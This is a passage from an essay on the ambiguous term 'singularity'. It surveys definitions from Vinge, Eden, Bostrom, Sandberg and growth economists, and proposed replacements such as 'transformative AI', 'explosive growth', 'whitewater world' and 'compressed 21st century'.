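After nine years, nobody could reliably tell the first row from the second with the kind of data historians have, although only one of them leads to a wall. Kurzweil concludes that the difference between a wall and a surge comes from "a rather subtle difference in our assumptions". This is a practical reason to have one word for both, since people in the early stages would not know which they were in. But a writer who says only "singularity" leaves out the assumption that matters most.

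A harder question for More is what "singularity" adds to "surge". He answers that it conveys a change of phase, an image that Henry Adams had already applied to history in 1909. The technology writer Kevin Kelly similarly says that the old-fashioned singularity was a phase transition, which people, himself included, later conflated with an intelligence explosion. More has kept the word, and in August 2025 his blog, *Extropic Thoughts*, carried a post entitled "The Non-Singular Singularity". When a reader objected that productivity growth had been slowing, More replied that many enthusiasts expect a break in the trend rather than a smooth exponential. He accepted that economic growth showed no sign of a break so far. The phase-change reading is therefore compatible with slow growth today, which also means that slow growth can't count as evidence against it.

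### The replies to Templeton

Templeton complained that the word was wrong for people who know the mathematics and meaningless to everyone else. Two replies to his post, *We need a better word than "Singularity"*, defend the word for different reasons.

In September 2004, Brian Atkins argued that the mathematical image nearly fits if a self-improving process drives the change. On a chart of the twenty-first century one metre wide, his hypothetical takeoff of 75.8 hours would take up less than a tenth of a millimetre, and any curve that rose enormously in that time would look vertical. But a takeoff lasting ten years would be ten centimetres wide. Atkins's defence works only if the hard takeoff happens, and people who disagree about how likely that is also need a word for what they are discussing.

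In January 2006 a reader called Steve argued more simply that the word was already well established. As a speaker of Esperanto, he knew how hard it is to change people's language, and he said Templeton would have to hurry if the singularity was as close as some people said. He was not worried that most people don't understand 1/x. He thought they probably had no interest in the subject or could learn the meaning, and otherwise needed only a pronounceable label that nobody else was using. He still suggested a replacement, to be less boring.

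Steve is right that replacing the word would cause difficulty. Even if a replacement succeeded, decades of books and papers would still use the old word, so readers would have to learn both. But he also favoured "singularity" because in mathematics it suggests something going to infinity. Templeton replied that Vinge's singularity does not go to infinity, and that people living after it might not be sure when it had happened. Vinge had called the suggestion of infinity the word's greatest weakness, and a word's being established is a weaker reason to keep it if people use it to mean different things.

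### Eden's three conditions

The computer scientist Amnon Eden tried to find out what the different meanings had in common. He had organised conference sessions on the subject in 2009 and 2010 and co-edited a book in 2013, *Singularity Hypotheses*, in which critics answered each essay. At the start, he found that the authors disagreed about whether the singularity was an event or a period, what would cause it, and whether it had happened before. Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy*, a report for policymakers, nevertheless concludes that all careful accounts of a singularity by the middle of this century share three features:

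- acceleration, in some quantity such as computing power or economic output
- discontinuity, a turning point in human history
- superintelligence, minds so far beyond ours that the usual measures of intelligence become meaningless

Superintelligence is the most useful of these conditions because it excludes the most. It rules out Ulam's sentence about von Neumann and the Industrial Revolution. It also rules out Hanson's next growth mode, which needs no superhuman machines, although Eden lists Hanson among the writers who developed the idea. Requiring superintelligence makes the AI sense of the word clearer but excludes the historical sense.

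Discontinuity is much vaguer. Eden allows it to last anywhere from a few hours to several decades, so More's surge would qualify, even though More says it is not discontinuous. Eden also discusses the physicist Eric Chaisson, who accepts acceleration and superintelligence but denies that the next step will be more important than earlier ones in cosmic history. Whether Chaisson believes in a singularity depends on how large a turning point has to be, which the definition does not specify.

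Eden acknowledges that the word is also ambiguous about where superintelligence comes from. It might come from machines, which many writers regard as a grave danger, or from people who enhance themselves, which others regard as humanity's greatest achievement. He says that using one word for both has caused endless confusion. His three conditions don't prevent this confusion, because both outcomes satisfy them.

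### The economists' two types

The most exact definitions come from growth economics. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2019) distinguishes two types of growth explosion. In Type I, growth rates increase without limit but are finite at any point in time. In Type II, the economy reaches infinite output in a finite time.

They get a Type I explosion by assuming that machines can do all the work of producing goods. Output is then A × K, where K is the stock of machines and A is the level of technology. If people invest a share s of output in new machines, and technology improves at a rate g, output grows at a rate of g + sA, ignoring wear and tear. For example, if technology starts at 0.1 and improves by 2 per cent a year, and people invest a quarter of output, growth begins at 4.5 per cent a year and reaches 7 per cent after 35 years, 12 per cent after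 70 and 22 per cent after 105. The growth rate keeps rising without ever becoming infinite.

A Type II explosion can occur if machines also do all the research. In the simplest version, dA/dt = A^(1+φ), where φ measures whether progress makes further progress easier or harder. This is the rule in the table above, with 1 + φ as the power, so any φ above zero produces an explosion. If φ is negative, because the easy discoveries run out, growth slows even though machines do all the work. An essential task that nobody can improve would also prevent the explosion, however intelligent the machines became.

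Definitions this exact let people find mistakes in the arguments built on them, which would be hard to do with a claim that history is approaching a wall. Aghion, Jones and Jones argued that a Type II explosion is possible even when machines do only part of the work, provided their share is large enough. In a copy of the paper on his website, Charles Jones has marked a step in the proof as wrong and credited the economist Philip Trammell with a correct one.

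Other economists have adopted the terms. Trammell and Korinek use both in *Economic growth under transformative AI*, and *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024) includes a "type II singularity". In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) simulate a case in which full automation of software research, with 5 per cent automation in other sectors, produces a singularity within six years. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) examines how uncertain the date is at which a model of AI research reaches infinity, and how early an observer could distinguish the approach to that date from steady exponential growth. In this literature, "singularity" has a settled meaning and there is no good reason to replace it.

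However, that meaning does not match what earlier writers had in mind. Aghion, Jones and Jones say in a footnote that Vinge appears to predict a Type II explosion and Kurzweil a Type I. Kurzweil's double exponential fits Type I, but Vinge had explicitly said that nothing would become infinite. The historical singularities fit neither type. Trammell and Korinek put the Industrial Revolution in a separate category, a permanent increase in the growth rate, from near zero to over 2 per cent a year. By the economists' definitions, Hanson's growth modes are not singularities, and no singularity has ever occurred.

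### Whether a definition is enough

Outside economics, the older associations persist. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), written for general readers, traces the name to the point where a function breaks down, usually because it has "shot off toward infinity". It then says that Kurzweil's function is an exponential, which never does this. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, uses the word much more loosely in the newsletter *Import AI 458* (2026). He asks how to get his mind right with "living through the singularity", by which he evidently does not mean infinite output.

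Eden blames films for much of the confusion. He says the popular idea of the singularity has become a robot uprising like the one in *Terminator*, and that critics often attack the film's plot when they mean to attack the scientific claim. Nearly all the careful authors had rejected that plot, but their definitions did not stop critics from confusing the two.

Experiments on technical language suggest that definitions may generally have this weakness. Shulman, Dixon and colleagues (2020) tested 650 people and found that jargon made scientific information harder to process even when the text supplied definitions. Readers could see a definition by placing the pointer over a difficult word, according to Physics Today's *Speak plainly to attract people to STEM, study suggests*. Hillary Shulman's explanation is that specialised words make people feel the message is not for them. In *The use of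 jargon kills people's interest in science, politics* (2020), she says that too many people think defining their terms is enough.

These results apply only indirectly to "singularity". The experiment measured how readers coped with difficult terms, whereas many people who hear "singularity" already have a meaning in mind. A definition then has to replace that meaning, which is probably harder than explaining an unfamiliar word, though the experiment did not test that. Familiarity also does not guarantee understanding. YouGov (2026) found that only 41 per cent of Americans who use AI daily could say what "LLM" stands for ("large language model"), compared with 34 per cent of all Americans.

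The findings on jargon have at least one exception. *Health authorities' health risk communication with the public during pandemics*, a review of research, describes an experiment in which technical terms did not make messages about COVID-19 harder to process, possibly because people were more motivated to understand an urgent risk. If people come to regard AI as equally urgent, they may also try harder to understand "singularity", but they would still need to know whether the writer meant Vinge's failed model, More's surge or an economist's infinity.

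## The case for narrower terms

Another way to deal with an ambiguous word is to stop using it and state separately each claim it has stood for. This goes further than defining "singularity" more carefully, because people can then accept one claim and reject the others.

### Bostrom's three claims

The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed such a division in his contribution to Hanson's online symposium, *Singularity and Predictability* (1998). He agreed with much of what Vinge expected to happen, but he found three different ideas under the one word:

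- verticality, a point at which the speed of technological development becomes extremely great
- superintelligence, the creation of superhuman artificial intelligence
- unpredictability, a point beyond which people can predict nothing, except perhaps what follows directly from physics

Vinge seemed to believe all three claims. Bostrom asked whether, if the first two came true and the third did not, people should say that there had been no singularity, or that there had been one and Vinge was mistaken about its nature. Bostrom called this a purely verbal question, but he thought people who left it unsettled would talk past one another.

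The claims are separable. *An overview of models of technological singularity* (Sandberg, 2009) describes a "linear" takeover in which machine intelligence grows at a constant rate while human intelligence stays the same. If all human ability lies between 95 and 105 on some scale, and machines start at 0 and gain one point a year, they overtake the least able person after 95 years and the most able ten years later. This is superintelligence without verticality, because progress never speeds up, and without unpredictability, because anyone who had the scale could calculate both dates in advance. People who mainly notice differences near their own level would still experience the last decade as a sudden leap.

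Bostrom gave an example of fast progress without superintelligence. He imagined a world with mature nanotechnology, in which machines could assemble almost anything molecule by molecule. He expected very fast progress by the standards of the time, but no singularity, because people would still have to solve enormous design problems. Vinge agreed, and thought the problems would become so complex that progress as a whole would level off. He saw verticality as only a plausible side effect of superintelligence.

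Bostrom objected most to making unpredictability part of the definition. He pointed out that this is a very strong claim, because it implies that we can know nothing about the world after the singularity. Anyone who believed it would have no reason to try to make the singularity go well, since nobody could tell whether an action taken now would help or do harm. He said the definition tends to create "a mental block". Hanson made the same complaint and asked Vinge to rebuke the fans who discouraged analysis of what would come after the singularity. Vinge replied that he liked to speculate about superhuman minds despite his doubts, and that if the takeoff was soft, doing so was "a matter of life and death". This largely concedes the point, because speculation could be that important only if it might be useful.

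Bostrom also expected a superintelligence to spread through space in a growing sphere, at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. If several superintelligences competed, economic reasoning should predict some of their behaviour. He argued that people could influence a superintelligence's values because they would create it. The world should then settle into one of a fairly small number of states, each realising as fully as possible some value held by the superintelligence's makers. He allowed that a serious mistake could produce values nobody intended, and imagined a superintelligence whose only purpose was to turn the universe into as many park benches as possible.

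The prediction about values is the shakiest, because it assumes that people can reliably give a machine the values they intend. But Bostrom's argument about the definition holds even if all his predictions are wrong, as long as people can sensibly argue about them. They could not do so if the singularity were unpredictable by definition.

### Nine meanings

Hanson had organised the symposium to examine one concept, but he admitted defeat in the mailing-list discussion. He wrote that by "singularity" Vinge seemed to mean only that "big changes will come when we get superhumans". Vinge had dramatic opinions about how soon and how fast the changes would come, but they were not part of his concept.

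By 2009 Sandberg could list nine meanings, which many writers combined.

| Meaning | Associated with |
|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Kurzweil |
| Technology that speeds up its own development | the computer scientist Gary Flake |
| Intelligence explosion | Good, Yudkowsky |
| Emergence of superintelligence | the Singularity Institute |
| Prediction horizon | Vinge |
| Phase transition to a new form of organisation | Heylighen |
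| Complexity disaster, in which growing interconnection leads to a crisis | Sornette |
| Inflexion point, at which growth begins to slow | Modis |
| Infinite progress in a finite time | few people, if any |

Two people who both say that the singularity is near may therefore disagree about whether change is about to speed up or slow down. Sandberg also complains that the word leads people to assume that the idea involves a mathematical infinity, so they dismiss all nine meanings as physically impossible, although almost nobody defends the infinite one.

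Sandberg thinks most uses of "singularity" fall into three main groups, and credits Bostrom with first noticing them in his comment. These groups resemble the three schools that Yudkowsky described in his 2007 piece for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where he complained that people mashed them together into "Singularity paste".

In *Superintelligence*, a book about the prospect and dangers of machines that surpass people, Bostrom (2014) writes that "singularity" has been used confusedly in many senses and has acquired an "unholy (yet almost millenarian) aura of techno-utopian connotations". Most of these senses had nothing to do with his argument, so he dropped the word in favor of "intelligence explosion".

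Bostrom begins *Superintelligence* with Hanson's growth modes. By his estimate, early humans needed about a million years to increase production enough to support another million people at subsistence level. By 5000 BC the same increase took two centuries, and in the modern economy it takes ninety minutes. But he puts little weight on this pattern, because he thinks there are stronger reasons to take machine superintelligence seriously. Dropping the word "singularity" makes sense in a book about machines, but the history may still need a name, since Bostrom only sets that history aside.

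### The debate between Naam and Dvorsky

In *Is It Time to Give Up on the Singularity?* (2014), George Dvorsky and Ramez Naam came to agree about the word "Singularity", though they still disagreed about superintelligent machines. *Popular Science* had called Naam, a science-fiction novelist, a "Singularity skeptic". Dvorsky, a futurist convinced that superintelligence would come, invited him to a written debate.

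Naam believed that people could in principle build machines more intelligent than themselves, though he thought this much harder than enthusiasts did. One of his objections to the word "singularity" was that in mathematics it means a division by zero, where a value jumps from a finite number to infinity. A machine twice as intelligent as a person would change the world a great deal, but that would not let it make itself infinitely intelligent.

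He also objected that people used the word for very different things and then invoked it as if it were magic. Whenever someone worried about illness, climate change or poverty, he said, they were told that the Singularity would take care of it.

Dvorsky replied that nobody was claiming infinity, only a rise to something very high in a short time. Naam answered that people should then stop using the word "singularity". He overstated the mathematical point, since a singularity need not involve an infinity, and Vinge had said sixteen years earlier that he was not claiming one. But Naam's reply is harder to dismiss, because a term is a poor choice if its defenders must first explain that they don't mean what it suggests.

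The complaint about magical reasoning is the stronger one, and Dvorsky accepted much of it. He had understood "singularity" to mean a social event horizon, a blind spot in people's ability to foresee what superhuman machines would do, and he thought the word was fine as long as people kept to that meaning. But so many other ideas had become attached to it that rejecting the whole subject was now fashionable. He also thought the word described what people did not know about the future, just as that future was starting to become clearer. He agreed to retire it and suggested "Machine Intelligence Explosion" and "Superintelligent Digital Ecologies" as more descriptive terms.

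They still disagreed about whether a machine that improves itself could advance quickly. Naam doubted it, because many important problems get harder much faster than computers get better. For example, if each extra delivery doubles the work of planning a route, a computer a thousand times as fast can handle only about ten more deliveries. Dvorsky was undecided, but he thought a machine might not need enormous processing power to do serious damage. Evidence could help settle this dispute about computing, and neither man needed the word "singularity" to state it.

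### How the Singularity Institute changed its name

The Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, the best-known research group with the word in its name, had dropped it the year before, but for other reasons. It became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) on 30 January 2013. MIRI (2013) explained that a separate organisation, Singularity University, had acquired its conference, the Singularity Summit, the previous December. The Institute had also agreed to change its name so that people would not confuse the two organisations. Sandberg quotes the Institute's definition of the Singularity, "the technological creation of smarter-than-human intelligence", which matches only one of Bostrom's three claims.

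The Institute then did market research, in which researchers said they might feel awkward working for an organisation whose name sounded too narrow or "partisan". They also recommended a very general name because the organisation's work might change. The Institute liked that the new name was easy to spell and reflected a shift toward technical research. The announcement mentions that staff and supporters had positive associations with the old name, and it does not describe "singularity" as ambiguous.

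*Singularity Institute is now Machine Intelligence*, a LessWrong post that linked to the announcement, gave a reason that the Institute had not: the word "singularity" had "pretty much lost its meaning", and a new name would spare newcomers some strange first impressions. That may have been a common view, but the renaming itself is poor evidence that researchers wanted narrower terms, because the Institute wanted and chose a broader name.

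### Intelligence explosion and recursive self-improvement

Recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system improves its successors and each successor does the same faster, is the process that would cause Good's intelligence explosion. It need not lead to an explosion, though people sometimes treat the two terms as synonyms. If the first redesign makes a machine 10 per cent more capable and each later redesign yields half the percentage gain of the one before, the machine ends up only about 21 per cent more capable than it began, however quickly the redesigns follow one another.

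Sandberg describes a model by Solomonoff in which the process does explode. It starts when machines reach roughly human ability and can join the community of computer scientists. A larger community makes computing power cheaper more quickly, and cheaper computing power means that the same budget adds more machines to the community. Solomonoff's equations combine into

dC/dt = R + A(C² − 1)/2

Here C is the size of the community, which starts at 1, R is yearly spending on AI, and A measures how much the community speeds up progress in computing. The C² term produces a finite-time singularity, as the square of the population did in von Foerster's model.

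Suppose computing power per dollar initially doubles every four years. If the budget at first adds as much research capacity in a year as all human computer scientists provide, the research community becomes infinite after about four and a half years. With a tenth of that budget it takes about 11 years, and with a hundredth about 21. Cutting the budget by a factor of a hundred therefore makes the explosion take less than five times as long. But the model assumes that further progress never gets harder, which Naam disputed.

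Both terms describe what machines can do and how they come to do it. They leave out everything that happens outside the laboratory, including whether anyone uses the machines and how the economy changes.

### Transformative AI

"Transformative AI" does the reverse, and defines AI by its effects. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, introduced it as Open Philanthropy's term for AI that brings about a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. He thought this left a lot of room for judgement, so he added a more detailed definition, which an AI system can meet in any of three ways:

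- It could do everything human scientists do, without their help, to develop a technology that later gets the main credit for such a transition.
- It could do the work that made up most of the world's full-time jobs in 2016, or more than half of its wages, at about the cost of employing people.
- It could be a technology such as surveillance or autonomous weapons that is itself the main cause of such a transition.

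Karnofsky wanted a broader term than "superintelligence" or "artificial general intelligence", which usually means a machine that can do any intellectual task a person can. An AI that could only read scientific papers, form hypotheses and design experiments might still speed up science enough to transform the world.

He acknowledges that neither definition strictly implies the other. The jobs-based test requires only that machines be able to do the work, so they could pass it before any employer used them. The rough definition requires the transition to happen, so nobody could be sure that AI had met it until the transition was well under way.

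The term "transformative AI" also soon became ambiguous. *Defining and Unpacking Transformative AI* criticizes its use both for changes on the scale of electricity or the internal combustion engine and for changes as drastic as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Open Philanthropy published a note to clarify that it meant an extremely large change, not what people usually mean by a "4th industrial revolution". A narrower term can evidently take on several meanings, as "singularity" did, although readers can at least check this one against a written definition.

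### Explosive growth

The economists' term, explosive growth, has a numerical definition. *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson, 2021) defines it as growth of more than 30 per cent a year in gross world product. Davidson's colleague Ajeya Cotra defines transformative AI by a similar threshold of 20 to 30 per cent.

*Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) sets a stricter test by requiring output to exceed 130 per cent of its highest level in any earlier year. The difference matters when output is recovering from a disaster. If world output fell from 100 to 60 and recovered to 90 the next year, it would have grown by 50 per cent but still be below its old peak.

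A numerical threshold makes it easier to compare forecasts. Davidson concludes that explosive growth by 2100 is plausible but far from certain. He contrasts this with a survey in which all the experts thought it 90 per cent likely that income per person would grow by an average of less than 5 per cent a year until 2100. The survey did not ask about explosive growth directly or mention AI, but its figures still show a disagreement that would be unclear if both sides had talked about a singularity.

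The number doesn't show what causes the growth or who benefits from it. The table applies three of the terms to one real case and three imaginary ones.

| Case | Intelligence explosion | Transformative AI | Explosive growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Industrial Revolution | No | No | No |
| Machines redesign themselves until they far surpass people, but their owners use them only for pure mathematics | Yes | Only if ability is enough | No |
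| AI surveillance makes governments impossible to remove, while the economy grows by 3 per cent a year | No | Yes, if the change is large enough | No |
| Software copies of human brains double the economy every month | No | Yes, if the copies count as AI | Yes |

### Current use

Researchers still use "explosive growth" for this purpose. Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* reports results from GATE, the research group's 2025 model of AI and the economy, and concludes that explosive growth may occur in a wider range of scenarios than the group had expected. The 2026 paper by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues on automating AI research, a plainer name for recursive self-improvement, also has "explosive growth" in its title. But it calls one of its results a singularity, so the narrower terms have not replaced "singularity" even among economists.

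Lawmakers have had to find something they can measure in advance. The European Union's AI Act, whose rules for the developers of large models began to apply in August 2025, refers to "general-purpose AI models". It presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A regulator can check this count before the model has had any effect, whereas explosive growth would show up in statistics only after the fact.

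### The sense left without a name

The main objection to the narrower terms is that they leave out the historical sense of "singularity". Three of the four refer to AI. The fourth, explosive growth, could have any cause, but the world economy has never grown by 30 per cent a year, so the term excludes every break that Hanson, Shalizi and DeLong describe. Karnofsky's definition makes its comparison with the agricultural and industrial revolutions but includes no word for the kind of event they were. None of the four terms covers the loss of foresight either. For example, an economy could grow by 30 per cent a year for decades and still be quite predictable.

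The best reply is that Bostrom's original division already covers the historical sense. Its terms "verticality" and "unpredictability" do not refer to machines, and together they come close to von Neumann's remark as Ulam reported it. Someone who thinks that history has passed through a singularity, or is approaching one, can make the two claims separately, using records of output and population as evidence for verticality and old forecasts as evidence for unpredictability.

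The threshold for growth can also be relative. *Explosive growth from AI automation* describes explosive growth as ten times faster than is typical in today's leading economies, and the same standard can apply to the past. In the figures Davidson cites, the growth of world output first exceeded 0.03 per cent a year around 5000 BC, 0.3 per cent around 1400 and 3 per cent shortly after 1900. The older figures are little better than guesses, but "a tenfold rise in the growth rate" would describe both the industrial era and a future AI boom.

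A description such as "a tenfold rise in the growth rate with a nearer prediction horizon" is enough for testing the claims, but it is less helpful for referring to a whole period, as historians do with "the Renaissance". But a single name would suggest that rapid growth and the loss of foresight come together. In the nineteenth century they mostly did not, since growth accelerated while the near future stayed fairly predictable.

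## The search for a new name for the period

Since at least 1997, people have been proposing replacements for "singularity" as the name for a period of rapid and unpredictable change. The most direct appeal is a short blog post, *We need a new word for the historical singularity*, published in April 2023, three weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4. The post argues that "singularity" once had a clear and useful meaning but has since lost it.

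The author describes von Neumann's idea as a loop in which technology improves technology in ever shorter cycles, until even the near future becomes unpredictable and social and economic structures struggle to keep pace. The author thinks that by 2000, after Vinge's essays, people had two sensible concepts, this one and a Singularity with a capital S that superintelligence would bring.

After that, he writes, the word "went off the semantic rails". It came to mean a future in which people upload their minds into simulated worlds, which enthusiasts usually describe as pleasant. This new meaning contradicts the old one, because describing life after the singularity in such detail means giving up the idea that it is unpredictable. The author believes that the new sense, mockingly called "the rapture of the nerds", has now taken over, and he concludes that von Neumann's concept no longer has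 a name.

The blogger is right that there is a gap in the vocabulary, but he oversimplifies the history of the word "singularity". Ulam's sentence about von Neumann does not mention a feedback loop or the near future, so the clear original meaning is partly the blogger's own reconstruction. The word's meaning was not settled by 2000 either, since Bostrom had already found three separate claims under it in 1998. Nor has the uploaders' meaning prevailed. Most people who use the word today mean the arrival of superhuman machines, and growth economists mean an infinity in an equation. None of these meanings is von Neumann's, so his idea still lacks a name.

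### "Whitewater world"

The 2023 post discusses "whitewater world", the label its author had been using for his posts instead. (For superintelligence he used "Skynet", after the computer network in the *Terminator* films.) The label covers posts about AI, the 2016 American election, workers who cannot manage office software, and the threat that electric cars pose to mechanics' jobs, so it is broad enough for the historical sense. But he didn't think "whitewater world" was the answer, and ended by asking whether anyone had a better term. He expected such a term to be useful for only a few more years.

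He does not credit anyone with the phrase, but the image goes back to Peter Vaill, an American professor of management. In *Managing as a Performing Art* (1989), Vaill described working life as "permanent white water". *Leadership in permanent whitewater* (Palus, 2008) quotes the central passage, in which managers learn to picture themselves paddling canoes on calm lakes, with occasional rapids between calm stretches, but in practice "you never get out of the rapids". Those words came from an unidentified participant in a conference session that Vaill was helping to lead in the mid-1980s, although Palus presents them as Vaill's own.

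The image became popular among people who run organisations. In *Keynote Address* (1999), the president of Ithaca College told university administrators that Vaill's metaphor was apt, if troubling. She quoted his warning that "no number of anticipatory mechanisms can forestall the next surprising, novel wave". But she also wondered whether someone in her position a hundred years earlier would have said the same things. This possibility is a serious problem for the metaphor, because a busy administrator could feel caught in rapids whether or not history was accelerating.

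The phrase "white-water world" also appeared before the blog post. *The White-Water World of Contemporary Organizations*, from the Library of Professional Coaching, credits Vaill with the phrase and applies it to a mixture of rapid change, patterned change, stagnation and chaos. In 2018 Ann Pendleton-Jullian, an architect, and John Seely Brown, a former head of Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, used it in the subtitle of their two-volume book *Design Unbound*. They define a white water world as "rapidly changing, hyperconnected and radically contingent" on *Design for Emergence*, a web page about the book. This is fairly close to the historical sense of "singularity", though "rapidly changing" does not imply that change is getting faster.

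Rapids have the same limitation, because they are fast but do not speed up from year to year. They are also more predictable than they look. Palus, an experienced kayaker, explains that the waves and eddies in a rapid form stable patterns, so any one spot looks much the same from moment to moment even though the water is always different. A skilled boater can read these patterns, which look random to a novice, and use the eddies to slow down, stop or even drift upstream. Palus concludes that turbulence in an organisation can likewise make prediction and control easier. This may be good advice for managers, but it describes something very different from a point beyond which human affairs could not continue.

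### The Spike, the transcendence and the Concept Horizon

The Australian writer Damien Broderick offered an early replacement in the title of his book *The Spike* (1997). The following year, in his comment for Hanson's symposium on Vinge, he explained that the curve of technological progress against time looks like a spike. He took Vinge to mean only that people would be unable to predict future technologies confidently, and he reported estimates that this would happen around 2050, or perhaps as early as 2020. Broderick knew that the idea sounded like religious prophecy, and thought it a pity that the dates fell so close to those of "the superstitious".

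"The Spike" is short and conveys acceleration better than most of its rivals. But it also suggests a fall, because a spike in prices or in a patient's temperature usually comes down again. It conveys little about unpredictability, because people who see a curve on a graph tend to think they can extend it.

The name "the Spike" did not spread far beyond Broderick's own writing. Vinge used "Spike" in his reply to Broderick only when quoting him. When Templeton asked the public for suggestions six years later, Broderick himself put the name forward. He considered "the Curtain" and "the Wall" but objected that neither conveyed acceleration. After complaining of how hard the problem was, he proposed "the Spike" and gave the address of his website.

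Peter McCluskey, another contributor to the 1998 symposium, thought the idea of a singularity usefully led people to expect change to follow an S-curve, speeding up and later leveling off, instead of a straight line. But he worried that the word's mathematical overtones led those with "apocalyptic tendencies" to expect a square wave, which jumps instantly from one level to another. He suggested "the transcendence" or "the transcension" instead, and hoped it was not too late to change the name.

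Vinge liked "the transcendence" in spite of its religious associations, unsurprisingly, since his novel *A Fire Upon the Deep* already had a region of the galaxy called the Transcend, where superhuman minds live. But the word is an odd choice for discouraging apocalyptic thinking. Broderick's comment quotes a warning from Sandberg, who had used "Transcension" for one of three kinds of singularity, in which people become more than human. Sandberg considered it the most dangerous of the three because people could easily treat it as destiny and stop asking questions. The word also leaves out acceleration, since people might transcend their limits very slowly.

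"Transcendence" reached a large audience in 2014 as the title of a Hollywood film about an AI researcher who uploads his mind. Early in the film, he relies on the older term to explain his own, telling an audience that some scientists call the coming event the Singularity but that he calls it Transcendence.

Alexander Chislenko, who also wrote for the symposium, preferred "Concept Horizon". He liked the phrase because a horizon depends on the observer and keeps moving, so different people can lose sight of the future at different times. This is more realistic than everyone losing sight of it on the same date. He thought most people had already reached their horizon, because they understood so little of the system they lived in that its future could hardly look more confusing. However, a name that applies to most people in 1998, whatever the pace of change, does little to identify a special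 period.

### Templeton's appeal

Templeton had published an electronic edition of *A Fire Upon the Deep*, and by September 2004 he thought Vinge's concept was important but badly named. In *We need a better word than "Singularity"*, he objected that, unlike a mathematical singularity, the change Vinge had in mind has no undefined point. Nobody could pick out the second at which language became capable of Shakespeare, for example. The name therefore leads people who know the mathematics to expect a break that isn't there, and the metaphor is lost on everyone else.

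Templeton wrote that 1/x increases "exponentially" as x approaches zero, but the growth is hyperbolic. His mistake strengthens his own case, because if someone explaining the metaphor can get this wrong, most readers are unlikely to learn much from the metaphor.

He suggested that a better term might use the image of a "blind corner", a sharp but not impossible turn that people cannot see around until they get there. He admitted that this leaves out the acceleration that causes the problem. He thought a better image for that was flying off a cliff, or the aeroplanes that turn into submarines in the film *Sky Captain and the World of Tomorrow*, which had just come out.

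Brian Hurt responded with the term "technological phase change". He wrote that ice follows regular rules until it melts, and that the water then follows new rules that nobody could have extrapolated from the old ones. Part of the ice can melt while the rest stays frozen, so the analogy allows for a gradual and uneven transition. Hurt also preferred the term because he thought physical limits, such as the speed of light, would keep anything from going to infinity. But melting is a poor analogy for acceleration, since ice stays at the same temperature while it absorbs heat and melts. Melting is also easy to predict for anyone who has seen it before, so the analogy works only if the technological change is the first of its kind.

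A reader called Sam suggested "tipping point", the term epidemiologists use for the moment when a small event turns a controlled infection into an epidemic. Change builds slowly and then happens suddenly, and people can identify the trigger only afterwards. The term comes closer than the other suggestions to conveying both speed and a loss of foresight. But it describes a moment rather than a period, and Malcolm Gladwell's 2000 bestseller had already popularized it for subjects as varied as shoe fashions and falling crime.

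Steve, the Esperanto speaker who defended the old word, suggested "The Emergence". He wanted a label that nobody else was using, but scientists already use "emergence" for complex behaviour that arises from simple parts, such as the movement of a flock of birds. Another reader proposed "the point of anthesis", the moment when a flower opens. Yudkowsky jokingly suggested "International Talk Like a Pirate Day" and regretted that the name was already taken. A latecomer to the discussion suggested "defining moment" in 2009.

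None of these names caught on. A year after Templeton's appeal, Kurzweil published *The Singularity Is Near*, which introduced "singularity" to far more readers than had seen any of the alternatives.

By 2011 the word "singularity" was well enough known to parody. In *Alternatives to the Singularity*, Raford (2011) invited fellow "grumpy futurists" to add to a shared set of slides, and within five days they had produced dozens of futures with names ending in "-ularity". In the Crapularity, 3D printers and spam fill people's spare rooms with rubbish that they have to pay for. In the Similarity, the different kinds of singularity become so alike that no one can tell them apart, and Sandberg had made a similar complaint about the word two years earlier. In the Ularity-ularity, language loses all meaning through self-referential wordplay. The jokes depend on readers knowing the original word,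 so they probably did more to keep it in use than to replace it.

### Names from the AI boom

The best-known recent alternative is the "compressed 21st century". Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, used the name in an October 2024 essay for his prediction that powerful AI could let biologists and doctors make 50 to 100 years of progress in five to ten years. At that pace, the progress made between the discovery of DNA's structure in 1953 and the completion of the Human Genome Project in 2003 would have taken five years.

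Amodei wanted to avoid the language of science fiction. He thought people too often discuss radical futures in a "sci-fi" tone, full of uploaded minds and space exploration, which makes others take their claims less seriously. He did not think such technologies were necessarily impossible, but he objected that the tone brings in unstated assumptions about what sort of future is desirable and puts off people outside a small subculture. He also disliked talk of AI as a route to salvation, and he preferred the term "powerful AI" to "artificial general intelligence".

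He used "the Singularity" only for a view he rejected, that superior intelligence would transform the world within seconds or days. He argued that experiments take time, useful data may be scarce, and laws and habits slow the adoption of even very good inventions. His usage limits the term to the most extreme form of hard takeoff, a much narrower meaning than Vinge's.

"Compressed 21st century" needs little explanation and comes with an estimated speed-up of about ten times. But nobody will be able to check that number exactly, because nobody will know what biologists would have discovered by 2100 without AI. The phrase also suggests that people will make roughly the same discoveries they would have made anyway, only sooner, which is almost the opposite of unpredictability. It cannot serve as a general name because it would make no sense for the nineteenth century.

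The phrase has had some success, and Amodei was still using it in a television interview in late 2025. It has not replaced "singularity" even at his own company, where co-founder Jack Clark wrote in 2026 about living through one. In 2025, the philosophers William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse used a similar phrase, "a century in a decade", to describe what an intelligence explosion might do, but they kept Good's term for the event.

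In January 2026 Amodei tried another phrase, "technological adolescence". He took it from the film *Contact*, in which an astronomer says she would ask an alien civilisation how it survived that stage without destroying itself. The phrase can cover nuclear weapons as well as AI, and it conveys danger better than any of the other names. But it does not suggest that change is getting faster, and it optimistically implies that adulthood comes next.

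Other recent writers have kept "singularity" and added an adjective to correct it, as in Farrell's "Slow Singularity" and OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman's "gentle singularity". Such phrases are easy to understand for people who already know the word, but they are as ambiguous as the word itself.

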